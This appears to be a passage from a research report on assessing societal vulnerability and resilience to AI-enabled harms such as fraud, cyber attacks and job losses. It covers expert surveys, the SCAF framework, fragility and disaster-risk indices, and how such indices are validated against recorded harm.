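When data are scarce, assessors can ask experts for their judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 AI risks, but experts rated only those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

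For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The difference between the two answers roughly corresponds to the adaptation term in the formula.

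With no new safeguards, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment at 11%. But the researchers deliberately described the measures very briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The improvement is therefore at best a rough estimate of what adaptation would achieve.

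The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users, and members of the public whom AI affects indirectly, received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power or data mostly received a 2, and AI developers a 3 or 4. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors for most risks, and finance as especially vulnerable to fraud. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks.

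The study defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Unlike the IPCC's current definition, this one includes exposure and excludes coping capacity, except where experts considered that capacity when judging how badly an actor would suffer. The experts' comments suggest that they interpreted the questions in different ways. One argued that attacks on AI systems harm users, but only developers and the organisations deploying the systems are really exposed to the attacks.

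Another expert asked whether harm meant the total or only the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that overestimates how healthy some patients' kidneys are, so fewer of them get transplants. Whether this counts as harm depends on what would happen otherwise, and the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. Another expert commented that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, this would have to count as catastrophic in the study, even if society as a whole was flourishing. These are the same problems of baselines and of gross versus net harm that arise in the formula, and asking more experts would not solve them.

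The ratings measure what experts believe, as the researchers stress, and only a comparison with later losses could show whether those beliefs are accurate. Agreement among the experts is weak evidence of accuracy. They reached the study's threshold for consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this gap arises because consensus required a majority to choose the median itself, and a median of 5 on a five-point scale already means that about half or more of the experts chose 5.

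The categories are also too broad to identify the people most at risk. "AI users" includes both the pensioner whose bank refunds her and the one who never gets her money back. The study has no ratings by country, so it could not be used to rank A and B. In addition, 79% of its experts came from Europe or North America.

### Old scenarios, missing losses and an invisible baseline

An outcome assessment can become outdated within months. Anterola and colleagues report how AI models performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In February 2026, the best model they list averaged 16 steps and did not finish in any of its ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. An assessor who had set the chance of success to zero in February would have calculated zero harm, however large the other terms were, and the April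 results would no longer have supported that estimate.

The simulation does not measure real crime, and two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. More attempts would narrow that range, but the result would still apply only to the model tested. Murray and colleagues favour automated benchmarks partly because more thorough studies of what a model can do, or how much it helps people, take a lot of work and quickly become obsolete.

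Official records can also miss much of the harm. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues cite an estimated worldwide cost of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under-reporting explains only part of this gap, since the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence.

Differences in reporting between countries can be even more misleading. Suppose half of the victims in A tell the police, because their banks require it before paying a refund, but only a tenth in B do. With the wider reach in B, the police would record losses of $45 million in A and $8.1 million in B. A's recorded losses would be more than five times B's, although B has more than twice the residual harm.

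Even with complete records, assessors could not tell how much of the harm AI had added. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's causal role is often much more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking or greenhouse gases. A victim of a text-message scam seldom knows whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. Even if the scammer admitted using AI, the scam might have succeeded without it. Comparing losses before and after scammers adopted AI could help, but banks, police and the public will have changed their behaviour over the same period.

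### When the attacker chooses the target

A flood assessor can estimate rainfall first and then look at the houses. This order does not work for fraud because scammers choose their targets, so the hazard depends partly on vulnerability.

Suppose that a town suffers n attacks a year and loses ℓ dollars in each, for a total harm of nℓ. A neighbouring town is weaker, and each attack there costs twice as much. If the hazard were like rain, the weaker town would suffer just as many attacks and lose 2nℓ. If attackers notice the weakness and strike twice as often, its harm is

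2n × 2ℓ = 4nℓ

If the number of attacks and the loss per attack both rise in proportion to weakness, harm rises with the square of weakness, so doubling the weakness quadruples the harm.

National averages hide this effect. If the stronger town suffers 100 attacks at $10 each and the weaker one suffers 200 at $20 each, together they lose $5,000. An assessor with only national averages would multiply the 300 attacks by $15, the average of the two towns' losses per attack, and get $4,500. The error grows as the weaker town's share of the attacks rises.

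Attackers want money, and the weakest targets are not always the most profitable. In the two-country example, scammers take an average of $10 from each person they reach in A and $9 in B, although people in B are three times as easy to deceive. Refunds in A do not deter the scammers, because the banks pay for them and the scammers keep the money.

Now suppose that A's banks block a fifth of the fraudulent payments. The scammers' average takings in A fall to $8 per person reached, so they switch their main effort to B. If the campaign now reaches 30% of adults in A and 90% in B, A's residual harm falls from $36 million to $9.6 million, while B's rises from $27 million to $81 million. The scammers steal less overall, $105 million instead of $117 million. But victims in the two countries together are left with $90.6 million in losses instead of $63 million, because the campaign has moved from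 a country with refunds to one without. An assessor who looked only at A would miss this increase and judge the banks' new controls a success.

Cheap AI could reduce scammers' need to choose between countries. If approaching each person cost $9.50 in wages, a scammer would profit in A and lose money in B. If software did it for a few cents, both countries would be worth attacking, and so would many poorer ones. The cost of a conversation in *I Do Intend to Deliver* suggests that this is already realistic for simple text scams.

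Labour shocks have no attacker, but employers may start automating where workers are cheap to dismiss or have no union. For both labour shocks and fraud, the assessor needs to know something about people's defences before estimating how many people the hazard will reach.

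## Assessing from present conditions: how a contextual assessment works

A contextual assessment starts with those defences. It needs no forecast, so it avoids many of the guesses in an outcome assessment. But it also produces no estimate of loss, which would be the most natural way to judge whether a weakness is serious.

### The procedure

Suppose a town council wants to know how well its residents could cope with phone scams. It first names a condition that might make coping harder, such as having nobody to ask about a strange call. It then states why this should matter. Many scams work only if the victim pays before talking to anyone, so a quick second opinion could stop the payment.

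The council needs this reasoning to choose an indicator. The census counts adults who live alone, but some of them have a daughter who always picks up the phone, and in some married couples, both people believe the caller. The share of adults who could reach someone they trust within ten minutes is a closer measure of the condition that matters, but the council would have to pay for a survey to get it.

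If the survey finds that 20% of adults have nobody to ask, the council still has to decide whether that is bad. Without a forecast of scams, it can't convert the figure into a loss in pounds, so it has to compare the figure with something else. Other towns' figures would show whether it is worse off than its neighbours, but they might all be doing badly. Its own figure from five years ago would show whether things are improving. A fixed target, such as 10%, would give a clear pass or fail, but is hard to justify without some idea of how much harm meeting it would prevent.

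The council could also compare groups within the town. If 5% of people in their forties and 45% of people in their eighties have nobody to ask, the council knows to help the older group first, whatever the right overall level is. This comparison suits contextual research best because it shows who is vulnerable. However, most published indices cover only whole countries.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

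Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework (SCAF) to assess a whole society in this way. They adapted the method from disaster research, where planners often have to assess a place with little data on past shocks. An assessor defines the outcome of interest and the capacities that should influence it, then picks measurable indicators for each capacity. The data can come from published statistics or from questionnaires that local officials or outside experts fill in.

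SCAF sorts indicators into vulnerability (in its narrow sense of background conditions), coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce risk over the medium to long term, including "transformative" ones that permanently change a system, such as AI tools that find and fix security holes on a large scale. The IPCC uses the term for the ability to adapt, whereas SCAF mostly uses it for measures a society has already taken. A rich, well-run country that had not yet prepared for AI would therefore have plenty of adaptive capacity in the IPCC's sense but little in SCAF's.

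The prototype covers two kinds of attack that advanced AI could make easier. These are its main indicators:

| | Cyber attacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital capacity; population health; crowding and travel; terrorist groups; access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; how widely people install security updates | Emergency plans and services; trained responders; specialists; medical stockpiles |
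| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; protection of critical infrastructure; AI literacy | Long-term health planning; screening of orders for synthetic DNA; threat sharing; citizen preparedness |

Economic development, state capacity, democracy and peace are further vulnerability indicators that apply to both kinds of attack. Measures of economic development include national income per person and the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day. Measures of state capacity include tax revenue as a share of GDP, the government's control of its territory, and the skill and impartiality of public servants.

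Most of these indicators could plausibly matter. A government that collects little tax cannot pay many investigators, and officials who favour their friends will leave other victims without help. Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier studies for many of the indicators, but they describe the selection as indicative only and leave the conceptual and empirical case for it to future work.

Some of the indicators, namely the number of cyber attacks and the presence of terrorist groups, describe the hazard rather than background conditions. In Australia, about 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyber attack, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian firms might have weaker defences, but they might also be more attractive targets or better at noticing attacks. Including past attacks in a score would also make the score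 look better at predicting later attacks than it is.

### Why the rejected definition matters

Gandhi and colleagues rejected a definition of vulnerability as the harm that would follow if a society made no meaningful response. That definition would have made SCAF close to an outcome assessment, because harm without a response is roughly the gross harm in the outcome formula, before the assessor subtracts recovery and adaptation. The assessor would then have subtracted coping and adaptive capacity, and each category would have had a clear role.

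To use that definition, however, an assessor would have to specify an attack and estimate the damage it would do in a country where nobody calls an ambulance or isolates the sick. No such country exists, so there is no data on which to base the estimate. Without the definition, an assessor can fill in the framework from present conditions, which makes SCAF a contextual assessment.

But this choice leaves the boundaries between the three categories undefined, so assessors can easily count one strength twice. The categories also have no common unit. Hospital beds and medical stockpiles would both limit deaths from a biological attack, but assessors cannot use SCAF to work out how many extra beds would make up for a missing stockpile.

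### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, partly because they expected the data to be public. They did not calculate a score, and they found the results hard to interpret because they had no definition of adequate resilience or comparable figures for other countries.

Many of their sources were themselves international rankings, which made the problem worse because a country can rank highly even if no country is ready. The Global Health Security Index ranked Australia fifth in the world for health system capacity, but Australia had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. The International Telecommunication Union placed Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024, according to the government's own figures. Good rules did not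 ensure that people followed them, as with Norway's building regulations before the storm of 1992.

Much of the data was old. The health security rankings dated from 2021. The evidence on training for chemical and biological attacks included a 2019 article reporting that the military's health command had run no such course since 2012, and a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held training in the previous year. Old data is less of a problem in a contextual assessment than in an estimate of what AI models can do, because conditions such as the number of hospital beds change slowly, although the share of computers with up-to-date software can change in a month.

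Other entries were weak for different reasons. One used the number of software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most developers do other work. A perfect score for communicating risks to the public appeared under both coping and adaptive capacity, and the rejected definition might have prevented this double counting. Another entry recorded that "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model, had given Australia a B- against a NATO standard.

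The trial led to four suggestions. Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, its government departments' cybersecurity, and its cyber workforce. These suggestions are sensible, and a minister could act on them without knowing what next year's AI models will do. But individual statistics, such as the 15% figure, support the suggestions better than the framework as a whole does.

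The prototype does not cover disinformation, most fraud or labour shocks, and would need many more indicators to do so. Gandhi and colleagues mention that Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days in 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. Dependence on one platform for news could matter a great deal in a disinformation campaign, but the closest indicator in their table is the share of people who are online. That share could be the same in a country with dozens of popular news sites and a country with one.

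### The version for companies

SCAF treats the condition of society as the context for a firm's decisions. The company version, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), instead measures how a firm's decisions about deploying AI agents affect society's ability to withstand failures.

It has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability: how widely the firm deploys agents, how much the agents may do without human approval, whether the firm presents them as colleagues, and which uses it forbids. Four concern coping capacity: whether people can stop an agent quickly, review a log of its actions, take over risky decisions, and repair the harm it causes. The other eight concern adaptive capacity and include public reporting of incidents, testing by outsiders, and defensive tools for others to use. The researchers based most of these on recommendations from a cybersecurity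 centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

They then tested the indicators on 21 of Microsoft's public documents. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and kept 142 excerpts. Coverage was strongest where resilience matched Microsoft's product strategy, as with tools that verify an agent's identity or defend against cyber attacks. It was weakest where a promise could be costly, as with emergency shutdowns, public incident reports, and remedies for people harmed by an agent. The documents also encouraged firms to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", which would increase society's exposure. Microsoft required further review and mitigation for models in its highest risk tier but did not rule out deploying them.

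The section on remedies shows why the researchers had to read the excerpts as well as count them. Repairing the harm from errors had 15 matches, which put it among the four indicators with the most. But Microsoft generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, and seldom to mean compensating anyone. Reading the excerpts is not fully reliable either. The researchers state in their summary that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their table of evidence lists two examples, including a system that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They have not yet tested whether independent readers would classify the excerpts the same way.

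Public documents also show only what Microsoft chooses to disclose. It may take precautions that it does not mention, or fail to carry out some it has described. The results for one company cannot show whether its competitors are better or worse.

Under the IPCC's definitions, the number of agents a firm deploys would count towards exposure, and the agents' autonomy would count towards the hazard. The company version is therefore not really a contextual assessment of the people who might be harmed, but it is still useful alongside one. For example, if a national assessment found that victims rarely get compensation, the company version could show which firms had promised to provide it.

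### What general measures of fragility cover

Governments and aid organisations have long measured the general condition of countries, and an assessment of AI-enabled harms could reuse their scores. The OECD began publishing on fragile states in 2005. Its latest edition, *States of Fragility 2025* (2025), drops the label "fragile context" and treats fragility as a matter of degree that affects every country.

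The OECD defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with insufficient capacity to manage, absorb or mitigate it. This definition includes exposure, unlike the IPCC's definition of vulnerability. In its *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard*, the OECD scores 177 countries and territories using 56 indicators, each classed as either a risk or a coping capacity. It combines the indicators into scores for six dimensions, and then into one overall score for each country or territory.

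| Dimension | Some of its indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Economic | Unemployment, government debt, tax revenue, bank branches |
| Environmental | Water stress, exposure to natural hazards, food supply |
| Human | Young people without work or training, inequality, social protection |
| Political | Corruption, political rights, courts' power over the government |
| Security | Deaths in conflict, criminal networks, government cybersecurity |
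| Societal | Trust between people, media freedom, access to justice, social exclusion |

Several of these are relevant to AI-enabled harms. Social protection can support people who lose their jobs, and a free press can expose false stories. But none of the 56 indicators measures trust in news, political polarisation, refunds for fraud victims, or the share of jobs that AI could do.

The OECD also chose many of its indicators for reasons that have little to do with AI. It includes unemployment because people without work may have less to lose by joining an armed rebellion and may feel more aggrieved. Today's unemployment rate could even mislead when assessing vulnerability to a labour shock, because a country where nearly everyone works in a call centre would have low unemployment but would lose most of its jobs if the call centres closed.

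Bank branches count as a coping capacity because access to finance helps people save and invest. Branch staff can help a customer check a suspicious request, but a country where people bank by phone may have few branches and excellent fraud controls. The share of adults who support the regime also counts as a coping capacity because it can reflect political trust. A government could make its country look more resilient on this indicator by winning supporters with propaganda.

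The data are too old to capture the recent effects of AI. The 2025 edition uses figures from 2023 or earlier, some from as far back as 2012. Where a country has no figure, the analysts estimate one from the 15 most similar countries. That is reasonable for a broad comparison, but a poor way to find out whether a particular country has a weakness that its peers lack.

The overall score can also hide large differences. OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) classifies 61 of 177 countries and territories as having high or extreme fragility. Ukraine is not among them, because its strengths in other dimensions and outside support offset its severe security problems. The chapter also reports that fragility rose in 29 of the OECD's 38 members. But most rich countries still fall into the same broad group, so the classification is of little help in judging whether Spain or Canada is worse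 prepared for AI-enabled fraud.

The Fragile States Index has a narrower origin. The Fund for Peace, an American non-profit, based it on a tool for assessing how vulnerable states are to collapse. Its twelve indicators fall into four groups:

- Cohesion: security forces, divided elites, and grievances between groups.
- Economic: economic decline, uneven development, and the emigration of skilled people.
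- Political: state legitimacy, public services, and human rights.
- Social: population pressures, refugees and displaced people, and outside intervention.

The maximum total is 120, and a higher total means more fragility. *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (Turner, Haken and colleagues, 2024), which covers events in 2023, gives Norway 12.7 and Somalia 111.3.

The index comes closer than the OECD's to measuring polarisation. Its indicator for divided elites covers political gridlock and nationalist rhetoric, and its indicator for group grievances includes scapegoating and hate speech. A campaign of false stories could probably exploit such divisions more easily than it could create them. But the index does not specifically measure fraud protection. The United Arab Emirates scores as less fragile (34.7) than the United Kingdom (40.8), but this does not show which country's banks are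 more likely to refund a pensioner who has been defrauded.

Disinformation could affect the index itself. Researchers derive provisional scores by measuring how prominent certain topics are in 45–50 million English-language articles and reports a year, so a flood of invented articles about unrest could raise a country's provisional score. Turner and colleagues compare these scores with official statistics and a separate review by researchers, partly to catch such errors, but the checks will have to improve as false articles become cheaper to produce.

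They also partly address the problem of the missing baseline. They consider comparing a country with its own past more useful than ranking it against others. Such a comparison would help show whether Australia was improving, but not whether it was ready.

The German development institute IDOS (2025) sorts states by their authority, capacity and legitimacy instead of ranking them on a single scale. It places Ghana and Sierra Leone among states that mainly lack capacity, and Russia and Venezuela among those that lack both capacity and legitimacy. This is useful because the weaknesses call for different remedies. A government without capacity may be unable to investigate fraud, while one without legitimacy may investigate a rumour and publish the truth but not be believed.

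These measures are most useful as a first check on whether the state could carry out a proposed remedy. For example, a law requiring banks to refund victims will achieve little where courts do not work and few people have bank accounts. None of these measures can replace an assessment designed for a particular harm.

### Is a society vulnerable in general?

Brooks's objection, that vulnerability means little without a specified hazard, applies to resilience too. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* accepts that resilience is always resilience "to something". But it also recommends building resilience against problems that nobody can fully specify, because people who can absorb and recover from shocks do not need a list of everything that might go wrong.

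These claims are consistent if the assessor names the kind of hazard but not the particular event, as with vulnerability. A fire brigade can buy hoses without knowing which house will burn, but hoses will not help with a different kind of hazard, such as a bank run. SCAF takes this approach. It uses separate indicators for each of the two kinds of attack, plus a short list that applies to both.

Even that short list may not apply to other hazards. A higher national income helps a country pay for vaccines but also attracts scammers. Internet banking increases exposure to online fraud, but it can also get emergency payments to people who have lost their jobs. Impartial public services are more likely to reduce harm across hazards, because fraud victims, unemployed workers and voters who need reliable information all benefit from officials who treat them fairly.

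Before calling an indicator general, an assessor should explain why it affects vulnerability in the same direction for every hazard in question, and few indicators will meet that requirement.

### Who is responsible for resilience?

The idea that society must prepare for AI now has considerable official support. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ends its 2026 chapter on risk management with a section on building societal resilience. According to the summary of that section in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, resilience can support the safe adoption of AI, but individual organisations tend to invest too little in it because the benefits are so widely spread. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international research agenda published in July 2026, has a chapter on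 societal resilience alongside those on risk assessment, development and control.

The case for resilience depends largely on the limits of other safeguards. *The AI evidence dilemma*, by the consultancy One Giant Leap, concludes from the Safety Report that no combination of safeguards can prevent every incident. A summary by the civil-society project CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, says layered safeguards will have to be combined with measures such as better detection tools and stronger institutions. The Safety Report does not propose specific policies, so it leaves open who should provide these measures.

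Critics may suspect that the public will be the ones expected to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* acknowledges that talk of resilience can make the spread of a technology seem inevitable and leave others to adjust. It notes that technology companies have used the word to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Its findings give the objection some support, since Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses makes customers responsible for safe deployment.

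SCAF could shift responsibility in the same way. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. The model might refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low, which keeps the burden on the developer. But they also suggest that a model with some ability to attack computers might be a lower priority in a resilient country. Taxpayers there could pay for better defences, only for developers to give them a more dangerous model as a result. The victims might also live elsewhere, because a criminal in a well-defended country can use the model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. A country's resilience is therefore a bad reason to relax safeguards against cross-border attacks.

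One reply is that researchers mean something more demanding by resilience, including reforms that give people better access to resources. This is true, but companies do not have to use the word the same way. A better reply is that the need for resilience does not determine who should pay for it. If organisations invest too little because the benefits are widely shared, governments can fund the defences themselves, require companies to provide them, or charge developers for them.

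The choice of defence affects who bears the loss. A leaflet that tells pensioners to hang up on strangers and a law that makes banks refund fraud victims could both count as resilience to fraud. With only the leaflet, a pensioner who makes a mistake loses her savings, while the law transfers most of that loss to the bank. An assessor who records who bears the loss under each defence, as well as whether the defence exists, can at least detect when losses are shifting to the public.

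## Turning indicators into an index and testing it against recorded harm

Ministers often want one score instead of twenty indicators, so they know which region to help first. To produce it, an assessor has to put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and average them. Each step involves choices that can change which region looks worst. Comparing the scores with recorded harm can show whether those choices were good.

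### Scales and weights

Hospital beds and trust in the courts have no common unit. A common solution is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest value in a group a 0 and the highest a 1:

Scaled score = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Suppose the share of adults with nobody to ask about a strange phone call ranges from 5% to 45% across a group of towns. A town at 20% scores (20 − 5) ÷ (45 − 5), or about 0.38. For indicators where a high value is good, such as hospital beds, the assessor subtracts the result from 1 so that a higher score always means more vulnerability.

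The score depends on which other towns are in the group. If a town with 85% joins, the first town's score drops from 0.38 to 0.19, although its residents are just as isolated. Extreme values can also hide differences between ordinary ones. Losses of $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion scale to 0, 0.009 and 1, whereas taking logarithms first gives 0, 0.33 and 1. Germanwatch (2025), a German environmental organisation, added a logarithmic step to the latest edition of its Climate Risk Index, which covers losses countries have actually suffered.

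Some assessors use ranks instead. The Social Vulnerability Index of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives each area a percentile rank on 15 census variables, such as poverty, disability and access to a car. Ranking limits the effect of extreme values but discards the size of the differences between areas. Three towns where 5%, 6% and 45% of adults have nobody to ask would get evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

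Even equal weights favor conditions measured by more indicators. If an assessor includes four measures of trust and one of refunds, trust makes up 80% of the score. Including two indicators that almost always rise and fall together also counts one condition twice. Experts can set the weights instead, but then the score depends on which experts the assessor asks.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

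Suppose a country scores 0.9 for its banks and 0.1 for its courts, where a high score is good. The arithmetic average is (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The geometric average, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A neighbour that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.5 either way, so it ties with the first country on the arithmetic average but is well ahead on the geometric one.

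An arithmetic average lets good banks fully make up for bad courts, while a geometric average lets them do so only partly. Which is right depends on how the harm works. A fraud victim whose bank refunds her automatically may never need a court, so good banks can make up for bad courts. If she has to sue the bank to get her money back, she needs both good banks and good courts.

The effect reverses when high scores are bad. If 0.9 and 0.1 measure weakness, their geometric average is still 0.3, but the country with one terrible institution now looks safer than its neighbour with two mediocre ones. An assessor who wants the terrible institution to dominate has to subtract each score from 1 before averaging. The scores become 0.1 and 0.9, their geometric average is 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a weakness score of 0.7.

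### The INFORM Risk Index

The European Commission, UN agencies and other humanitarian organisations use both versions in the INFORM Risk Index, which estimates the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries. It has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, from the Commission's science service, combines them as follows:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

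This is a geometric average with equal weights, so if any dimension is zero, the risk is zero. A country that scores 9, 9 and 1 gets about 4.3, compared with 6.3 on an arithmetic average. The lower score makes sense when the 1 is for hazard and exposure, because a country that cyclones don't reach suffers no cyclone damage. It is harder to defend when the 1 is for lack of coping capacity, since even excellent institutions are unlikely to cancel out most of the effects of widespread poverty.

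Within the dimensions, the developers often reverse the scores before taking a geometric average, so that the worst problems count for more. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) explain this step in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. They also approve of the geometric average at the top level, which they say favours countries with balanced scores. But it favours them only when high scores are good. In the formula above, high scores are bad, so a country with unbalanced scores appears safer than a balanced one with the same arithmetic average.

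The audit also shows that the official weights can be a poor guide to what drives a score. Human hazards, such as war, and natural hazards have equal weight within their dimension, but the combined score reflects 86% of the variation in human hazards and only 45% of the variation in natural ones. The overall index is almost uncorrelated with some of its measures of exposure to earthquakes and tsunamis. One reason is that natural hazards seldom occur in the same places, so averaging them dilutes each. Japan scores above 9 on four of the seven natural hazards, but its combined natural-hazard score, the highest in the world, is only 8.3.

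Missing data can also distort scores. Luxembourg has no figure for adult literacy, so the developers average its other communication indicators instead. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek calculate that this amounts to giving Luxembourg Malaysia's literacy rate of 95%. The error is probably harmless there, but in a country with fewer strengths, the same method could hide a serious weakness.

INFORM's vulnerability dimension covers people and households, and its coping dimension covers institutions and infrastructure, but the data do not separate the two cleanly. Socio-economic vulnerability correlates more strongly with lack of coping capacity (0.90) than with the vulnerability dimension it belongs to (0.81). SCAF's designers also found this boundary hard to define.

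Lagüera González and Smallenbroek then recalculated the index 5,000 times, filling gaps in the data in different ways and moving the weights by up to 25% in either direction. They concluded that the scores and risk categories were robust. But every run they describe used a geometric average, though they varied the small constant that the developers add to avoid zeros. The exercise does not show how much an arithmetic average would change the results. It also cannot establish that the index is right, because badly chosen indicators can produce consistent but wrong results. The auditors call statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient.

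### Using one sense of vulnerability to test the other

If poverty or distrust makes people less able to cope, places with more of either should suffer more residual harm from a similar hazard. Validation tests this by checking whether contextual indicators predict recorded outcomes. Without outcome data, there would be no way to tell whether a contextual score was wrong.

The test has to account for hazard and exposure, because a town that scammers never phone will lose nothing to phone scams, however isolated its residents are. Eriksen and Kelly (2007), in *Developing Credible Vulnerability Indicators for Climate Adaptation Policy Assessment*, point out that an inability to respond has visible consequences only intermittently, for example during extreme weather. Several years with little recorded harm are therefore poor evidence of resilience.

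The outcome also has to match what the indicators are supposed to measure. An index of how reliably banks refund victims should predict how much money victims get back. Testing it against the number of people deceived would make it look useless, because a bank that refunds every victim may have as many victims as a bank that refunds none.

Indicators also need to be measured before the harm occurs, because a disaster can cause the poverty that an assessor later uses to explain the damage. They then need to be tested on cases that were not used to select them. If an assessor tries 100 meaningless indicators and keeps those that pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will pass by luck.

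### Indicators chosen by their link to deaths

Brooks, Adger and Kelly (2005), in *The determinants of vulnerability and adaptive capacity at the national level*, used outcomes to choose their indicators, keeping the candidates that had a strong statistical link to national deaths from climate-related disasters. They added up the data over decades, which reduces the influence of any single catastrophic year.

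Choosing indicators by how well they fit recorded deaths is better than choosing them because they sound plausible or because the data are free. But the index can't be properly tested on the same deaths, because the indicators were chosen to fit them. A proper test needs deaths from a later decade.

The Joint Research Centre notes that disasters mostly kill, injure and displace people in developing countries, while the economic costs are concentrated in industrialised ones. Indicators that predict deaths may therefore be bad at predicting financial losses. This is a good reason not to apply them directly to fraud or job losses, which seldom cause deaths.

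The IPCC's 2022 report also found that floods, droughts and storms in the previous decade killed people at many times the rate in highly vulnerable regions as in regions with very low vulnerability. A gap that large is unlikely to result from choosing one kind of average over another. But comparing the two extremes does not show that an index can rank the countries in between, which an aid agency with a limited budget usually needs to do.

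It also doesn't show that a complicated index is better than a simple one. INFORM has 74 indicators, but its overall score correlates at 0.80 with one of them, the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A demanding test would measure how much the other 73 improve the predictions.

### Five American indices and 67,000 local disasters

Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, compared five indices with what happened in ten southeastern US states from 2000 to 2012. Their data covered more than 67,000 cases of a disaster hitting a county, with over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. For property losses, they estimated this equation:

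ln L = β₀ + β₁I + β₂ ln C + β₃ ln M + β₄ ln R + error

Here L is the county's loss in one disaster, I is its score on the index, and C is the value of its buildings and other capital, which represents exposure. M is the strength of the event, and R is how often disasters strike the county. The number of interest is β₁, which should be positive for a vulnerability index and negative for a resilience index, because more resilient counties should lose less.

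They ran similar tests for deaths and for the number of federal disaster declarations in each county. In the table, "no clear link" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Index | Property losses | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) | Opposite of expected | No clear link | Opposite of expected |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
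| Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| University of South Carolina's Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
| CDC's Social Vulnerability Index | As expected | As expected | Opposite of expected |

No index passed all three tests. According to the abstract, two indices explain disaster declarations, but the detailed results support this only for SoVI. Declarations are also the weakest of the three outcome measures because they depend on government decisions as well as damage.

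Agreement between two indices is poor evidence that either measures resilience. BRIC and CDRI scores have a correlation of 0.81 in the counties that both cover. Higher CDRI scores went with lower property losses, as expected, but higher BRIC scores went with higher losses. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because CDRI covers only 143 counties on or near the Gulf coast, while BRIC covers 736 counties and leaves out Texas and Louisiana.

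The test is also easy to pass. Bakkensen and colleagues checked only the direction of each link and whether it was statistically significant, because a one-point difference means something different on each index. With thousands of observations, an index could pass while explaining very little of the damage.

Some of the indices also used data from after the damage. RCI uses figures from 2009 and 2010, but the losses include those from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A city that Katrina had impoverished could get a bad score partly because of the damage the score was supposed to explain. These results therefore show which indices fit past losses, but are weaker evidence about which would have predicted them.

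### Hurricane Sandy and the dispute over the CDC's index

Few researchers have run such tests. In *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019) searched a decade of research on indices of social vulnerability to natural hazards and read 116 abstracts. They found eleven studies that compared an index with what happened in disasters, and only about half of these accounted for the severity of the hazard.

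They then tested four models on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012. They used census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, and included only tracts that were in the flood zone and had recorded harm. They controlled for maximum water depth and also allowed for neighbouring tracts tending to have similar losses, since treating each tract as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

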